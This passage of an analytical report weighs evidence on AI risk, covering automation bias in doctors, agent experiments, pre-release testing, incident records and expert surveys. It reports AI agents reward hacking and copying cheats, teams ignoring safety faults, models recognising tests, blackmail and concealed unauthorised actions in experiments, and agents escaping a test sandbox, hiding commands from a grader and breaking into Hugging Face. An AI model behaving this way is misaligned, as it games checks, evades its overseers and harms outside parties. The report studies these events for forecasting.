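| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The uncaught-error example began by assuming that reviewers caught 90% of errors, but here the least experienced readers caught about 20% and the most experienced about 45%. Hospitals would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these shares may not apply to more accurate systems.

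Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did compare accuracy with a baseline. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

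People who often accept bad advice from an AI can still do better with it overall. For example, doctors who are right 80% of the time on their own (odds of 4 to 1) would be right about 98% of the time if correct advice multiplied their odds by ten. If wrong advice brought them down to 20%, as with the least experienced radiologists, they would gain 18 percentage points when the AI was right and lose 60 when it was wrong. They would therefore do better with the AI as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 23% of cases. Medicine without AI also does a lot of harm. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States.

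Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

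A more recent randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for overreliance in real clinics. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about errors, because accepting one bad suggestion in fifty would hardly change the average note, and copying a correct assessment would not change a note if the doctor would have written the same thing anyway.

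Experience clearly helped in the mammogram experiment, though very experienced readers still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. Explanations help less dependably: *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing doctors the reasons for an AI's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice. The evidence on training is indirect. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study in which an AI made spoken suggestions during the consultation, found a sign of overreliance. It cites other work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they also learn how it works, but a larger average benefit could come entirely from making better use of good advice, rather than from rejecting wrong advice.

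Doctors also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Both kinds of forecast should account for this, because it means that people would check AI least carefully where its abilities most exceed their own.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Warnings and second reviewers have been tested in much larger experiments on AI agents than on doctors. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis of each in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent that passed the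 faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, where an automatic check marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid told them that code that passed the tests would count as accepted.

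Catching the cheat afterwards only partly stopped later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent in each case saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with a note that the reviewer had rejected it, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

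Warnings worked well if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat before the record marked the cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after acceptance, 82% cheated. Repeating the warning also helped. In teams with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

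About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the evidence is narrower than the total makes it look. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may not do the same. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and gave agents a problem they could not solve honestly.

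The cheating did not always carry over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The effect was stronger within a single conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The cheating therefore depended heavily on what an agent could still see, which organisations can control more easily than they can retrain a model.

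### Faults that nobody in the team owns

Agents in a team can also allow harm without breaking any rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

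The two goals conflict. The program was tested on the records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient,

while a budget of $1,000 pays for the treatment of only 14 people. The agents had to decide how many lives to give up for the savings.

When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's, which is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models, and 5 points or less for the two least capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An organisation that tested Mythos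 Preview on only one of these tasks would have learned little about how it behaved on the other.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else, which psychologists first studied in bystanders to emergencies. The programmers in the team ran the finished program on real data less often than the single agent did, so they noticed fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to try to fix the failures they noticed. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4.

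That calculation can't prove the cause, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random, and another AI identified them from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome. The tests of remedies are better evidence, since the researchers chose which teams got which remedy. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Having programmers review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The same combination also worked best on the news task, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

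All the models were Anthropic's, and the comparison counts the single agent's choice as the right one, although someone who cared more about the budget might prefer the team's. But the experiment reproduces in software the kind of institutional failure that neglect forecasts predict, in which an agent sees a fault, decides that it belongs to someone else's part of the job, and leaves it. A company that adds reviewers may think it has improved its checking when it needed to put somebody in charge.

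### Tests that models recognise

Developers and governments also test the most advanced models before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI took as a sign that training matters more than ability. When testers questioned the models afterwards, less than half the time the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong. AISI did not think that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Even so, the result shows that overseers cannot rely on asking an AI whether it followed the rules.

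Training can apparently change such behaviour quickly. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released five months earlier. According to Help Net Security's November report, the new model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

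AISI found the same problem in its own tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Considering the possibility doesn't mean the model believed it. A model may also behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test, but the test results can't show whether it does.

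Imagine a model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers see misbehaviour in only

0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02,

or 2% of runs. A model that never thinks about tests and slips up at random 2% of the time would get the same score. In real use, with nothing to make it suspicious, the first model would be 25 times worse than the second.

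Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's concern that models recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, and that a model might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic has responded by building more realistic tests, some based on transcripts of its own staff at work, but these will help only if models don't learn to recognise them too.

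A second line of defence is to monitor a model while it is in use, usually by having another AI read its actions and reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known faults. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with the conclusion but not with most of the reasoning. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section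 in Anthropic's Risk Report* attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to their training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR had extensive company data for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

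The reviewers' reason for judging the risk low matters more to a superintelligence forecast than the judgement itself, because the forecast assumes that models will keep becoming more capable. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, the judgement becomes less reassuring as they improve. Better alignment or monitoring would then have to keep the risk low, and outside reviewers do not yet find either convincing.

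### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think that forecasts of superintelligence lead people to worry about extinction and neglect the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter.

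The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the first study, they also made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third study, people who had read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher than the control group did, a difference that could easily be chance. The published p-value implies that the true effect in that study was probably between a fall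 of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Headlines therefore distract individual readers only a little, if at all.

Institutions might react differently from survey participants, who can rate both dangers highly, because a small regulator has to choose what its staff work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions right after participants read a few headlines, which is much less exposure than years of news coverage. Their experiments seriously weaken the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only one danger at a time, but testing the claim about institutions would require a study of budgets and policy agendas.

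### From the laboratory to everyday use

A failure rate from an experiment applies to the situations that the experimenters built. In one well-known test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an agent in a fictional company and tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. As Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) explains, the researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the figure doesn't predict what it would do in everyday use. A rough estimate of failures in use would be

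uses × share of uses that resemble the test × failure rate in the test.

The experiment provides only the failure rate, 96%. Estimating the number of blackmail attempts also requires the number of uses and the share of them that resemble the test. With ten million uses, there would be about 10 attempts if one use in a million resembles the test, and 9,600 if one in a thousand does.

Good results have the same limitation. Exame reports that several later Claude models did not attempt blackmail in the original test, but that Anthropic thought prior knowledge of the test might have influenced them. Even without that problem, zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A model that has stopped blackmailing people in one scenario may also still behave badly in others. In a follow-up that tested agents for sabotage and other misconduct, Gemini 3.1 Pro took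 unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs of one scenario and hid 11 of them. The researchers warned that the results cannot be used to rank models by safety, because there were only twenty runs per model and the scenarios were chosen because they expose faults.

Extrapolating to far more capable systems is harder still, because misbehaviour in the experiments does not rise or fall steadily with capability. The gap between teams and single agents was largest for the most capable model on one task, but smallest for that model on the other. In AISI's tests, more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox far less often than the model before it. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

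The experimenters also knew the right answers. Vaid knew which test was faulty and could count how often an agent cheated. Dratsch and colleagues knew the correct rating for every mammogram, so they could count how often a radiologist was wrong. People overseeing a superintelligence may lack this advantage, because there will often be no known answer to compare with work that no human expert could have done.

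## Recorded incidents and case studies

Unlike experiments, incident records cover situations that nobody arranged, but they include only the harms that somebody noticed, traced to a machine and reported.

### How people count AI harms

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth, 2026) about events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm (Our World in Data, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives totals of 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that editors added another 148 between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. That is a rate of almost 600 a year, but it isn't comparable with the 362 because editors also add older events. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals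 for past years keep changing.

Incidents also differ greatly in size. A fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering counts as one incident, and so does a government system that sends out hundreds of thousands of wrong bills.

The OECD runs a monitor that finds AI incidents automatically. Its supplier processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,629 entries, eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database, partly because it also includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. The top entry that month was a warning from China's spy chief about AI and national security, and it involved no actual harm.

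Either total can rise while AI becomes safer, because

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported.

The number of incidents the AI Incident Database recorded per year rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the share of harms reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by 20%. The database doesn't record how much people use AI or what share of harms are reported, so it can't show which happened.

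As a partial substitute, the OECD's monitor compares the number of incidents with the number of all news events about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the monitor, found that this ratio was stable while the number of incidents grew, but according to the monitor's own page the ratio has fallen. Neither finding shows that AI has become safer per use, because more news about other AI topics, such as AI companies' share prices, would lower the ratio even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

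News coverage also follows editors' interests. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some had gained coverage relative to others, some had lost it and some had fluctuated. A theme can lose coverage because the harm has become rarer, or because it has become too common to be news. A neglect forecast predicts the second case, which a count of news stories would wrongly show as an improvement.

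MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of whether eight language models could classify incident reports as consistently as expert reviewers. Even perfect classification would leave out incidents the press never heard about, including most near misses. American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence since 1976, but AI companies have no comparable shared system. METR has asked them to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

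### What official inquiries found

An inquiry that can summon witnesses and documents can find out who knew about a fault. Press reports rarely show this. But governments seldom hold inquiries into faults that somebody fixed before they caused a disaster, so these cases can't show how often neglect leads to harm.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt, a scheme based on simple automation rather than AI, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The software would therefore flag this person for unreported income while on benefits.

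Anyone who had done casual work could have spotted the problem with averaging income to calculate welfare debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention this. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for benefit appeals, ruled that debts calculated by averaging had no legal basis. The department did not change the scheme or appeal the ruling. An appeal would have led to a published decision. A law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, and officials left its advice in draft. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in total from more than 400,000 people. Robodebt was expected to save a lot of money, so the officials who knew about the fault had a strong reason not to look into it.

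People did most of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although the tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out applications for staff to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. Officials treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often made them repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had wronged parents and owed them compensation, but her superiors did not act on her advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these families. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents to the officials without changing how the officials treated them.

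In March 2018, an Uber test car driven by AI software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it lost the tracking history it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone.

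Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. Its cameras could have shown managers when drivers were distracted, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and blamed Uber's poor safety culture for letting it happen. The news site The Information reported that an operations manager, Robbie Miller, had e-mailed executives five days before the crash to warn them about unsafe cars and badly trained drivers. Vasquez, the driver, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, although it had been in a much better position to fix the problem.

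The most serious recent claims about chatbots are still allegations. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight American states have also sued, claiming that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and violence. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

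If British Columbia is right, OpenAI had the warning signs and did not pass them on. But such decisions are difficult because the crimes are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and a filter flags 90 of the attackers but also 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 for every attacker it caught. Staff who read the flagged conversations could rule out most of them, but they would get used to false alarms, and a court would have to decide whether they should have recognised a real threat.

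### Faults that people find faster than they fix

AI now finds many software security flaws that people used to miss, and maintainers can struggle to keep up. Suppose AI reports 100 real flaws a month to a project whose maintainers can repair 20. After a year, 960 known flaws would remain unrepaired, and attackers with similar AI could find the same ones.

The maintainers generally want their software to be safe, unlike the officials behind Robodebt, who had a reason to ignore the fault. But many are volunteers with limited time, and somebody has to check each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. Their backlog resembles that of the caseworkers in the earlier example, who could clear only 12,000 cases a year, except that here faster detection has filled the queue.

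The size of a backlog of flaws is a poor measure of danger, because most flaws never lead to an attack. That could change if criminals get AI that writes attacks as quickly as other AI finds flaws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

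The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can break into software. Each agent receives a program and has to use one particular flaw in it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks are probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 that OpenAI uses. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be especially persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to the public.

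From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for others in an internal service that agents used to download software. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the service this way. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, appointed owners for shared equipment and vetoed one another's plans.

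The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method, so they spent days trying to deceive the grader instead of simply submitting the answers. OpenAI had no such grader, and the agents could have received full marks immediately.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this imaginary check. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle users' datasets, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of source code. Early on 12 July, most of the leading agents stopped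 at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It later replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, though this would probably ruin their own chances of passing. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had disguised some of their commands, apparently to test ways of fooling the grader.

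OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. Models had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with the systems around a task, and did so more often as training went on. Agents had also learned to leave each other messages. Staff had several chances to notice before the attack became public.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents were still using such boards a month later |
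| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff linked this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic crashed the download service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator rights | OpenAI closed that route and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
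| 19 July | A security tool detected agents breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. In early July, the leaders in charge of incidents did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered, although other staff had already seen both. The failure was therefore partly due to neglect by those staff, much as programmers in the experiment with AI teams noticed faults and left them to somebody else.

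### The lawsuit and the two readings

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

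The complaint also includes a count of near misses, which public databases lack. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without the number of test runs. ExploitGym alone involved tens of thousands of agents in July.

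Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, goes further and describes the break-in as a model doing "exactly what it was told", through gaps that nobody knew about. Neither part of that description fits the record well, because the agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw, and OpenAI staff had known about some of the gaps since May.

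Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave the opposite reading in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra wrote that compared with known cheating six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

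The 50% is an impression, since nobody can measure how close an AI is to a takeover. Cotra also acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term. METR found that they often reasoned about how to evade automated checks but showed only rare and weak signs of trying to deceive people, who would have been the main concern for an AI that wanted to outlast its test.

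Poor containment explains how the agents got out, and the missed warnings support Bonta's account of OpenAI. But poor containment doesn't explain why over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack once it was under way. A better-isolated test would have stopped them, but they would have been just as willing to attack. The disagreement that matters for a superintelligence forecast is whether companies can keep building environments that contain such agents as the agents become more capable.

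If containment was the main problem, break-ins should become rare in the next few years once companies repair their test environments, even as models improve. If the main problem is the agents' behaviour, they should keep finding new ways out, including at companies with different safeguards. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has had similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across all major AI companies, so the behaviour is not peculiar to OpenAI. According to the complaint described by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. That is worrying, but it may only show that the repairs were unfinished.

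Researchers could separate the causes more quickly by running the same model again with only solvable tasks, then with no way to contact other agents, then with stricter instructions, to see when it stops trying to break out. OpenAI has done part of this, and found in preliminary tests that models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. This favours the containment reading, although models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. Outsiders can't do the rest of the experiment because OpenAI has deactivated the research model that led the attack, and METR could not run it.

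The existing evidence also has gaps on the most important points. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* covered events only up to 13 July and left out the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they warn that it may have described the agents' behaviour too charitably. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report objected that OpenAI chose the scope and could remove material. METR states in the report that it stands by its conclusions and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. A trial might force OpenAI to disclose who knew what in May and June, which would settle much of the argument about neglect, but it would not show how the agents would behave behind better barriers.

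### Events without a base rate

A base rate is the number of times something has happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Incident records can provide one for familiar harms if somebody also counts how often the systems are used, but estimating the rate of rare events still takes a lot of data. Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles when one of them killed Herzberg. That is about 33 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a little over one for American traffic as a whole. Because there was only one death, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from just under one to about 190.

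Nobody can calculate a base rate for human extinction by AI, or for the collapse of a civilisation that neglected many smaller faults, because neither has ever happened. The lack of a catastrophe so far says little about how likely one is. If the risk were 26% every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through ten years unharmed:

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05.

Ten years without such an event therefore rule out only yearly risks above roughly that level, and only if the risk is constant. In superintelligence forecasts, the risk grows as AI becomes more capable, and in neglect forecasts it grows as people use AI more and check it less.

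## Expert surveys that put probabilities on both outcomes

When an event has no base rate, researchers can ask well-informed people how likely they think it is. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked the same people about both small and very large disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

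### Small and large disasters

In its ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since a single airliner can carry more people. The causes that forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons. They named transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon less often. None of these causes requires superintelligence, but only some result from neglect. An uncaught infrastructure error fits a neglect forecast well, whereas a cyberattack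 also needs an attacker. The 62% covers both kinds of cause, and the published medians do not give a separate figure for each.

The same people also gave probabilities, under two scenarios, that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

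| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario comes close to superintelligence, but the scenarios describe progress only up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI still has 70 years to improve before 2100, so the slow column can include risk from AI more capable than today's. Only the 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, applies to AI near its present ability, and it covers less than five years.

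Even with rapid progress, the panel's 5% for 2050 is about a twelfth of the 62% it gave to the smaller event. Most of these experts evidently expect disasters that society survives. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves laws and institutions less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen after the first disasters. Some expected these to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Anyone who forecasts catastrophe through neglect has to assume that those rules would come too late or wouldn't work.

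The panel estimated an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

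The next wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 years in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one. The experts expected hardly any change in life satisfaction.

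In these answers, rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of catastrophe by 2100. For the smallest catastrophe that qualifies, which kills 800 million people, that is 64 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would offset those deaths in about 56 years. This rough comparison leaves out longer lives and every other benefit, but it also leaves out larger catastrophes. A panel can therefore put a 10% chance on a disaster of this scale and still be hopeful overall. In the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

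### When the experts expect AGI

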